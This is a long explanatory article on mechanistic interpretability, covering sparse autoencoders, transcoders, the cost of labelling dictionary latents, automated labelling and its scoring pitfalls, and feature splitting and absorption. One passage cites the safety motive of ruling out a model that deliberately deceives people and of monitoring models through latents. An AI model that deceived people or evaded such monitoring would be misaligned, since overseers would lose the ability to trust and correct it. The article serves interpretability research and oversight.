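# The cost of interpreting dictionary features, and other ways to decompose a neural network

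## Activations, weights and learned features

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs, much as an engineer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers usually begin by breaking the network into parts that a person can study one at a time. One widely used method, dictionary learning, rewrites the network's internal state as a combination of a few items from a learned list that can be millions long. A person or an automated procedure then has to find out what each item stands for and how the items affect one another, which can take a great deal of work. Attempts to reduce this work include arranging the items in a hierarchy, reading the connections between them from the network's weights, and splitting up the weights themselves or making them sparse.

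### What a network represents and how it computes

Training sets a network's *weights*, which then stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for each input. The network multiplies an activation vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to get a new vector $Wx$. Between these multiplications it applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

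Modern language models are mostly transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a starting vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the rest of the computation as a series of additions to that vector, which they call the *residual stream*. Each block of the network adds to it twice:

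$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The first addition comes from an attention layer. Its heads, indexed by $h$, move information from other tokens' streams into the current token's stream. The second comes from an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies the nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The entries between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons. After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

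Elhage and colleagues say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by an input matrix, and "writes" when it adds its output to the stream. Both operations are linear, so multiplying one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix gives the "virtual weights" that connect the two layers directly.

The simplest matrix that reads and writes is a *rank-one* matrix. It is the product of a column vector $u$ and a row vector $v^\top$, and it acts on an input like this:

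$$(u v^\top)\,x = (v \cdot x)\,u$$

The dot product $v \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ extends along $v$, and the matrix returns $u$ scaled by that number. It reads along $v$ and writes along $u$, so any part of the input at right angles to $v$ has no effect on the output. For example, if $v = (1, -1)$ and $u = (2, 1)$, the input $(3, 1)$ gives a reading of 2 and an output of $(4, 2)$. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number needed. Except in trivial cases, infinitely many sets of rank-one matrices add up to the same matrix. An MLP neuron similarly reads along a row of the first matrix and writes along a column of the second, with a nonlinear function in between.

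An activation vector shows what the network represents at one place on one input, for instance that the current token belongs to a Polish surname. The weights determine how the network gets from one such state to the next on every input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses the surname example to illustrate this difference. Suppose that an experimenter intervenes on the representation of Polish surnames before an MLP layer and finds that a certain unit after the layer depends on it. This result holds for the input tested, but it doesn't establish whether English surnames would also activate the unit, or whether a Polish surname might fail to activate it on another input. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, gives the same reason for decomposing weights in its summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*: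 reading activations does not immediately explain the computations that produced them.

### Why neurons respond to unrelated things

Some neurons respond to a single property of the input, but many respond to a mixture, which makes them harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examines a small language model in which a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an older image classifier, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When a polysemantic neuron is active, we can't tell from its activity alone which of its several causes is present.

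In the standard explanation, a network represents a *feature*, meaning a property of the input, as a direction in the space of activations. Neurons are the axes of that space, and feature directions need not line up with them. A network can also represent more features than the space has dimensions, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls *superposition*. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, so some feature directions must then overlap, and a reading of one picks up traces of others. This effect is called *interference*.

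For example, if three features in two dimensions are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is three unit vectors 120 degrees apart, whose tips form an equilateral triangle. The dot product of any two is −½. Projecting an activation vector onto each of the three and applying a ReLU recovers the features.

| Features present, each at strength 1 | Projections onto arrows 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU |
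|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature exactly when it occurs alone, because the ReLU removes the negative interference. It recovers two features together at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only when features are sparse (rarely present). If each feature occurs independently on one input in twenty, two or more coincide on about 0.7 percent of inputs, compared with half of all inputs if each occurs half the time. The axes of this space are also polysemantic. If arrow 1 lies along the first axis, that axis responds to all three features and the second axis responds to two.

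Elhage and colleagues produced such arrangements by training very small networks to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, the networks stored only as many as they had dimensions. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, in directions that were not all orthogonal. The experiment shows that superposition can arise in training, though they say it is unclear how much carries over to real networks. Superposition would at least be useful in transformers, because halfway through a 50-layer model of typical proportions, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about a hundred to one.

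Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and individual neurons still responded to several things. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favors the neuron that responds to two features, even though it is harder to interpret. This result persuaded them to leave the network unchanged and look for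 better units after training.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, an interpreter would like a list of those directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small neural network that learns one. It takes in an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries and tries to rebuild it from a few of its own $m$ units, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. Many papers call these learned units "features" too, but a separate word, *latent*, is useful because a latent may or may not match a feature of the network. The full set of latents for one place in the network is a *dictionary*. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the autoencoder computes

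$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The first equation is the encoder. Row $i$ of the matrix $W_e$ is the direction along which latent $i$ reads, the vectors $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and $f$ lists the resulting activations of the $m$ latents, none of them negative. The second equation is the decoder. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, in proportion to its activation $f_i$. Training chooses the matrices and offsets that minimise, on average over the data, the loss

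$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its copy. The second is a sparsity penalty, a constant $\lambda$ set by the researcher times the sum of all latent activations. The columns of $W_d$ all have length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns.

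Researchers report sparsity as *L0*, the average number of latents active per token. The loss penalises the sum of activations instead, because a count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. A larger $\lambda$ lowers L0 and makes the reconstruction worse.

Sparsity also makes the problem solvable. Inferring $m$ numbers from a smaller set of $n$ numbers generally has no unique answer, but it can have one if nearly all of the $m$ numbers are zero. Bricken and colleagues preferred the autoencoder to stronger algorithms partly because it can handle very large datasets, and partly because an algorithm much more powerful than an MLP layer might recover features that the network cannot use. The loss does not measure whether a person can understand a latent or what the later layers do with it.

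### The hopes behind *Towards Monosemanticity*

The transformer in that 2023 paper has one block, with a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens, then trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its MLP activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents most closely. One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the latent and 98 percent of those that activate it most strongly. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and no single neuron played a comparable role.

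One of the authors also scored a random sample of latents and neurons out of 14 for interpretability, without knowing which were which. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents, whose activations he judged separately for each range of strength.

They tested how much of the layer the dictionary captured by replacing the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. The dictionary with 4,096 latents preserved 79 percent of the layer's benefit, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5 percent. The paper itself calls these percentages overestimates, and they probably are, because the baseline is a model whose MLP activations are all zero, which is an unusually bad model.

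The broader hope depended on splitting a network's internal state into components that could be understood separately. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the size of the network, and Bricken and colleagues saw no other way to survey them. A good dictionary would then let researchers work out how much each feature contributed to a given output, watch for particular features while the model runs, and change its behaviour by turning features up or down. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a summary for general readers, described dictionary size as a "knob" for the resolution of the picture, since larger dictionaries divide broad latents into narrower ones (*feature splitting*). It suggested that the next main obstacle was engineering. Bricken and colleagues were more guarded in the research paper, where they wrote that even if autoencoders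 fully solved superposition, researchers would still have to turn a great many microscopic findings into an understanding of the whole.

### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes a state of the network, so it has the same limits as other methods that read activations. With one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, any influence of an early latent on a late one passes through many neurons. Each neuron has its own nonlinearity, so the strength of that influence varies with the input.

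A *transcoder* avoids this by standing in for the layer. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, apart from details of the offsets, and differs in its training target. Dunefsky and colleagues write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the input to the MLP layer, $\text{TC}(x)$ the output of the transcoder, $z(x)$ the activations of its latents and $\lambda_1$ the sparsity constant. An SAE's output has to match its own input, while a transcoder's output has to match what the MLP layer would have produced. Each latent now reads along its encoder direction before the layer and writes along its decoder direction after it. If transcoders replace two MLP layers, the direct contribution of a latent in the first to a latent in the second, on the same token, is the first latent's activation times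 a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder direction with the second latent's encoder direction. Only the activation depends on the input.

This convenience did not seem to make the latents much harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE at the same layer of Pythia-410M, an openly available language model, without knowing which latents came from which. They found 41 of the transcoder's latents interpretable and 38 of the SAE's. The samples are too small for this difference to mean much, but the results give no sign that transcoders are worse.

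Transcoders trained separately for each layer often contain near-copies of the same latent in one layer after another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

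$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the latents that read at layer $\ell'$, and $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions they write at layer $\ell$. Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the dictionaries ranged from 300,000 to 30 million latents, with roughly a hundred active at each token position. On a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers with the largest cross-layer transcoder they had trained for it. They excluded easy cases from the test prompts, and the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the rest.

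A replacement can match a network's outputs while computing them differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built network of two MLP layers that checks whether exactly one input is true in each of two pairs. The first layer checks each pair, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced every output perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents were ever active. Its first-layer latents wrote the final answer directly, like entries in a lookup table. The loss favors this shortcut because a latent that is already active can write to further layers with little added penalty, whereas activating another latent later adds a new one. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, the same kind of transcoder often had more than three times as many latents active in the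 first layer as in later ones. Single-layer transcoders trained in the same way did not show this imbalance. That fits the explanation, but the evidence is indirect because nobody has an independent record of the steps GPT-2 takes.

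## What makes a decomposition costly to interpret

The *interpretive burden* of a decomposition is the work a person must still do to understand the network from it. It depends on how many units need labels, how many are active on a single input, and how many interactions between units need explaining.

These quantities can differ enormously. Following Claude 3.5 Haiku at one token position with its largest cross-layer transcoder involves about a hundred labels and 4,950 pairs of latents that might interact. Learning everything the transcoder can represent involves 30 million labels and about 450 trillion possible pairs. A whole prompt falls in between. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports an average of 4,188 active latents per prompt in a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B and 5,190 in one for Gemma-2-2B, counting a latent again each time it recurs.

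### Error that the units leave out

A decomposition can also look easy to interpret because it omits much of what the network computes. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4. Their SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising activations, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

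The same SAE scores a nearly perfect 98.2 percent on the older measure that Bricken and colleagues used, because the baseline is again a model with its activations set to zero. This SAE is more than two years old, so we can't infer much from its error about what newer dictionaries can achieve. But the choice of baseline matters for any dictionary, and a list of labels doesn't show how much it leaves out.

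A decomposition can also have low error and still be hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly, by assigning a separate latent to every possible vector. It would have an L0 of one and no interactions within a token, but it would only be a list of the network's states. A very good result on any one of the counts, or on error, therefore doesn't rule out a very bad result on another.

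### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, combine several of these quantities into one number. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend, to within an agreed error. The sender transmits the decoder once, and then the latent activations for each token. The *description length* is the total number of bits sent, and among dictionaries with the same error they prefer the one with the shortest description. For the activations on one token, they give the approximate upper bound

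$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $D$ is the number of latents in the dictionary and $B$ is the number of bits needed for the strength of one activation. Each active latent costs $\log_2 D$ bits to identify and $B$ bits to measure. They apply this to an SAE for GPT-2 small and two extreme alternatives, with 7 bits per activation:

| Description of one token's activations | Calculation | Bits |
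|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| The 768 original activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last case, which is 7 times 1,999, although its formula adds the two numbers. The SAE has the shortest description either way. The comparison is somewhat biased in the SAE's favor, because the SAE captures only 93 percent of the variance in the activations and the alternatives lose none of it.

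The bound is loose because it also pays for the order in which the sender names the latents, which carries no information. Naming which $k$ of $F$ latents are active takes about $k\log_2(F/k) + 1.44k$ bits when $k$ is much smaller than $F$. Two hypothetical dictionaries illustrate what this number leaves out:

| | 4,096 latents, 32 active | 65,536 latents, 16 active |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to name the active latents | about 270 | about 215 |
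| Pairs active together on one token | 496 | 120 |
| Labels to write | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Possible pairs | 8.4 million | 2.1 billion |

The larger dictionary shortens the description of each token, but it has sixteen times as many features to label and 256 times as many possible pairs.

Ayonrinde and colleagues include the dictionary's description length in principle, since the sender has to transmit the decoder, but they treat it as a constant that becomes negligible as the amount of data grows. That is reasonable for a machine encoding billions of tokens, but a person has to learn the dictionary before using it. Suppose each label takes 150 bits, or about ten tokens of text. The 61,440 extra labels in the example then take 9.2 million bits. At a saving of 55 bits per token, it takes about 170,000 tokens, the length of a long novel, to save that many bits. A researcher who studies a few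 dozen prompts would read too few tokens to make up for the extra labels.

The formula also leaves out interactions between latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues deal with these through a separate requirement, *independent additivity*, that the explanation of several latents together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. They argue that nobody could otherwise understand a large dictionary, because the number of pairs grows with the square of its size and larger combinations grow faster still. "Big", "blue" and "ball" add up in this way, but "fake" and "diamond" do not, because a fake diamond isn't a diamond. An SAE's decoder satisfies the requirement for the reconstructed vector, since it adds one vector per latent. But the later layers of the network are nonlinear, so the effects of two latents on the output need not add.

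### How many units someone has to read

The argument for interpreting every unit is about safety. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues wanted reason to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. They thought a complete list of features would be a large step towards this, because researchers could then make claims about all of a network's features. Such a list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

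They did not expect the proof to be as simple as finding no deception feature on the list, because a model that knows about the world has to represent deception, for example to understand a crime novel. The useful claim would be that no feature related to deception takes part in certain computations. Proving that requires knowing how features interact as well as what their labels are. The dictionary's error must also be small, since a dangerous computation might lie in the part it misses. The list could also be extremely long. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a summary of the work on the 16-million-latent SAE, estimates that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features.

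Many other tasks require interpreting only a small share of the latents. OpenAI hoped that the GPT-4 latents would be useful in the short term for monitoring the model and steering its behaviour, and both can begin with a handful of well-understood latents. Researchers also use latents to form hypotheses about text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier work in which a latent labelled "mentions being surprised or shocked" predicted engagement with news, and one for food safety issues predicted lower restaurant ratings. Researchers can check such hypotheses directly against the text without interpreting thousands of other latents. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* ranks the active latents on a prompt by their estimated effect and labels at most 100 of them, about one in forty for the Llama model.

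I think the disagreement is mostly about what someone wants to establish. A partial account can show that a particular latent contributed to an output, but it can't rule out other contributors, and Elhage and colleagues wanted that kind of assurance.

### Labels written by language models

Language models can label latents so that people don't have to read them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open pipeline for this, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). It runs a model on 10 million tokens of text and records where each latent is active. For each latent, it then gives another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens with the activating tokens highlighted, and asks for a short description.

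The pipeline then scores how well the label predicts the latent's activity on other excerpts. In *simulation*, the older method, a scoring model is given the label and predicts how strongly each token activates the latent. In *detection*, it only judges whether an excerpt contains an activating token. In *fuzzing*, it gets an excerpt with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the label. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of 81 labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

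Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels at $200 per million latents. Checking them by fuzzing or detection with Llama 70B added about $6,000 to $7,000 per million, some thirty times as much. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* used more expensive models, GPT-5.2 for labelling and GPT-5 mini for evaluation, and estimated a total of 2.35 cents per latent. At that price, labelling and checking all 16 million latents of the GPT-4 SAE would cost about $376,000, which a large laboratory could afford. A billion latents would cost $23.5 million and a trillion would cost $23.5 billion. Money is therefore a weak argument against interpreting every latent in existing dictionaries, though it might become a strong one if OpenAI's higher estimates of dictionary size are right.

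Accuracy is a bigger problem, because labels often describe a broader category than the one that activates the latent. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that responds to the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet the label "stop" still gets a high simulation score. They expect such errors to become more serious in larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent with the plausible label "third-person singular verbs". Sentences written to fit that label did not activate the latent, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

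Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried a more demanding test. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time, for one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They then replaced the transcoder's encoder with a language model that read each latent's label and the text, and predicted how active the latent should be. With good enough labels, the rewritten network would have behaved much like the original, but its predictions were about as bad as when the layer's output was set to zero.

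Much of this failure arises because few latents are active on any token. With 32,768 latents, a predictor that correctly recognises 99 percent of the inactive ones would still produce more than 320 false positives per token, ten times the number of latents that should be active. With the labels in the experiment, the predictor recognised only about 80 percent of inactive latents, which implies more than 6,500 false positives. Adjusting the predictions to match each latent's usual range of activity removed many of these but also removed correct predictions. The predictor was Llama 3 8B, a weak model by current standards, so a stronger one might do better with the same labels. Paulo and Belrose attribute most of the failure to labels that lack detail.

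Newer methods try to improve the labels by testing them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that proposes several competing labels, writes prompts to distinguish between them and revises the labels based on the results. On models from the Gemma 2 family, its labels were better than those from a single attempt. *DECODE* (2026) gives human experts a visual tool for finding out why automated labels fail, which brings back some of the work that automation was supposed to remove.

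The scores can be misleading. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results for 500 latents of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores labels and their scores. Most of the excerpts that activated a latent had been cut so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the label, had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels and 0.5 for chance. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code, but a rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their reconstructed positions, did almost as well.

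The scoring models may not have relied on the shortcut. Very few of the stored examples could show whether they did, and those showed no sign of it. The labels also carry some information, though much less than one might infer from the scores on the stored examples. Chen found that, on ordinary text cut at random points, one scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the right labels and 0.013 when it was given labels from other latents.

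A low score may also mean that the latent makes no sense, rather than that the label is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separate these possibilities with an *intruder test*, which uses no label. A judge sees five excerpts and has to pick the intruder, the one that does not activate the latent. The other four activate it at similar strengths. A random guess would be right 20 percent of the time. Success suggests that the activating excerpts have something recognisable in common.

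Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, another small language model. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent of the time when the excerpts came from the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80 percent, and about one in seven scored below 30 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so a language model can plausibly run the test at scale. The sample was small, and the only human judges were the researchers who designed the test. Still, the result suggests that many latents are coherent, and that at least some failures of automated labelling come from the labels.

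### Labels for interactions

Even perfect labels would describe each latent separately. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) makes this point about *attribution graphs*, which trace how the latents active on a prompt affect one another and the output. Labels written from examples of a latent's activity leave out these effects, and most attribution graphs have too many nodes for a person to read.

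Language models can also help group the latents in an attribution graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model the latents' labels and asked it to sort them into groups with a shared meaning. On automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. For questions about capitals that take two steps to answer, it found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. *ADAG* (2026) automates the whole process for MLP neurons, from tracing their effects to describing the groups. These methods reduce the work substantially, but each graph covers a single prompt. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had another language model pick out the interesting ones for people to review, but this still falls far short of a general account of how the latents interact.

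How much these interactions matter depends on how close the effects of latents are to additive. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured this in several language models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one position, removed different subsets of them and recorded how some behaviour changed, such as the language model's preference for a verb that agrees with its subject. They then fitted an additive model, in which each latent has a fixed effect and the effects are summed, to the results from 256 subsets, and calculated how much of the variation across 128 other subsets it failed to predict.

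Some variation remained unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, but often not much. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained share was about 2 percent. Replacing the latents' directions with random rotations that covered the same space raised it to 12 percent, so the SAE's own directions make the effects more nearly additive. Adding a term for each pair of latents improved the predicted ranking of the subsets only slightly, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. The pair terms mattered more when several latents were combined to steer a model on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, where they raised the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

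This result is fairly encouraging for reading latents separately, at least when explaining an ordinary output. But the experiment covers only 16 latents at one position, and it uses their measured effects, which a label doesn't supply. Other work finds meaning in combinations that separate labels might miss. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) changed the meaning of texts in controlled ways and found that changes in the set of active latents did not track human judgments of how much the concepts had changed. *PolySAE* (2026) presents an autoencoder whose decoder has extra terms for pairs and triples of latents. The learned pair terms did not simply reflect how often two latents occur together, and some appeared to capture meanings that depend on both.

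### Short descriptions and human understanding

Description length is a useful guide to the effort of interpretation only if people find shorter descriptions easier to understand. Shorter descriptions aren't always easier, since a compressed file is shorter than the document it encodes but nobody can read it. Ayonrinde and colleagues require independent additivity partly for this reason, but there is little evidence that people find short, additive descriptions easier to understand.

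Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different sizes to the same reconstruction error and compared the latents. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones with few active latents learned shapes close to whole digits from the training data. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes, which many digits share. Strokes seemed to the researchers to be the most natural parts of a digit, but they did not test whether the strokes helped anyone else understand the network.

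Shorter labels are easier to read, but they can leave out part of what a latent responds to. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues believed that shorter labels are generally more useful, though none of their scores accounted for length. They also found that labels based only on a latent's strongest activations were more concise but failed to describe its weaker ones.

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) come closest to directly testing whether shorter labels help people understand latents. They replaced free-form labels with expressions in a small structured language, which were more concise and about as accurate. In user studies, these expressions helped people form accurate ideas of what activates a latent. But they were also more consistent than ordinary labels, so the benefit may not come from their length.

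The intruder test suggests that a longer description can sometimes work well. Four excerpts of 32 tokens are much longer than a ten-word label, but they were often enough for a person to recognise what a latent responds to. Paulo and Belrose therefore reject the assumption that a latent is interpretable only if someone can state its meaning in a few words.

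## Why larger dictionaries produce narrower features

Many latents in a large dictionary each cover part of what a single latent covers in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues saw this when they trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same small language model. The smallest dictionary has one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The middle one has three, and the largest has many more.

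As a dictionary grows, several narrower latents can replace a broad one, which is called *feature splitting*. In one example, a base64 latent split into three. One responds mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. Together, the three cover about the same tokens as the original latent. Splitting gives a reader more labels to learn, but each label can still be accurate.

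In *feature absorption*, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs that have its feature, because a more specific latent fires there and supplies the general feature's direction along with its own. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption*, where they found a latent that fires on words starting with S but not on "short", which has its own latent. They count absorption as a harmful form of splitting because it makes labels wrong. A reader of the label "starts with S" has no reason to suspect the exception and can't discover it from examples on which the latent fires.

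### Dogs and corgis

The sparsity penalty can produce both effects. Suppose that a network represents "dog" by a direction $d$ and "corgi" by a direction $c$, both of length one and at right angles to each other. Every corgi is a dog, so the activation vector for a corgi is always $d + c$. For any other dog it is $d$. A dictionary with two latents can reconstruct both vectors perfectly in two ways:

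| Decoder directions | Activations on a corgi | L0 | Sum of activations (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ and $c$ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $d$ and $(d+c)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 and $\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 1.41 |

The merged latent in the second row has length one, like every decoder column, so it needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ to produce $d + c$. Both dictionaries have no reconstruction error, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lower with the merged latent under either measure. This reduction depends on the "dog" latent being inactive on corgis. A simple encoder can do this. If the latent's encoder direction is $d - c$, its activation is 1 on other dogs and 0 on corgis, so its correct label would be "dogs except corgis".

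Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the specific latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the general direction. The "dog" latent then has an activation of $1 - \delta$ on corgis, and the reconstruction remains perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1. In their proof, the activations on a corgi add up to $2 - \delta$, which falls to 1 because they let the decoder columns have any length. If every column must have length one, the sum is

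$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

which falls from 2 to 1.41. It falls the whole way, so training can reach full absorption in small steps that each lower the loss.

The same example leads to splitting when there are more breeds. Suppose every dog in the data belongs to one of ten breeds, and each breed has its own direction at right angles to $d$ and to the other breeds' directions. If the dictionary has only one latent for dogs, the best direction for it is close to $d$, which captures what all dogs share and misses the breed. With a few more latents, the dictionary can have a merged latent for each of the most common breeds and a general "dog" latent for the rest. With ten, it can have a merged latent for every breed, which reconstructs each dog perfectly with one active latent and leaves no latent for dogs in general. An eleventh latent could represent dogs in general, but then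 two latents would be active on each dog.

Merging "dog" into ten breed latents leaves ten latents to label instead of eleven, but their interactions take more work to interpret. If five later latents depend on whether the text is about a dog, a reader must follow fifty connections from the merged latents, instead of five from a single "dog" latent.

When features vary independently, giving each combination its own latent also increases the number of labels needed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with three colors and three shapes. Six latents, one for each color and each shape, can describe any colored shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active. With a hundred colors and a hundred shapes, the first approach would need 200 latents and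 the second 10,000.

Merged latents can also take the place of latents for rarer features. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, an online essay, considers a dictionary with three latents for three features, two of which often occur together. The dictionary might use one latent for each common feature alone and the third for their combination, leaving out the rare feature. Suppose that the three feature directions are orthogonal, that the rare feature occurs alone, and that the sparsity constant $\lambda$ is 0.1. Each time the common features occur together, merging lowers the loss by 0.1 × 0.59, or 0.059. Each time the rare feature occurs, leaving it out adds an error of 1 and removes a penalty of 0.1, raising the loss by 0.9. Merging therefore lowers the total loss if the common pair occurs more than about fifteen times as often as the rare feature. The essay also argues that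 a wider dictionary might not help, because it could use its new latents for the same pair in different proportions.

### First letters

Chanin and colleagues first looked for absorption in synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They trained an SAE with four latents on sums of four orthogonal features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a general one, the specific feature's latent absorbed the general feature's direction, and the general feature's latent did not activate when both were present. The two features that remained independent were unaffected.

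Absorption was often incomplete when the data were less regular. When the strength of the general feature varied somewhat, its latent still fired weakly alongside the specific latent, at 0.22 instead of 1 in one example, but it did not fire if the general feature was weaker than usual. Absorption was also less severe when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time.

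For a real network, they used spelling, because the first letter of a word is easy to check. They gave Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, prompts that ask for a word's first letter. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from activations with known answers. They then searched hundreds of publicly available SAEs, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, for the latent that best matched each probe.

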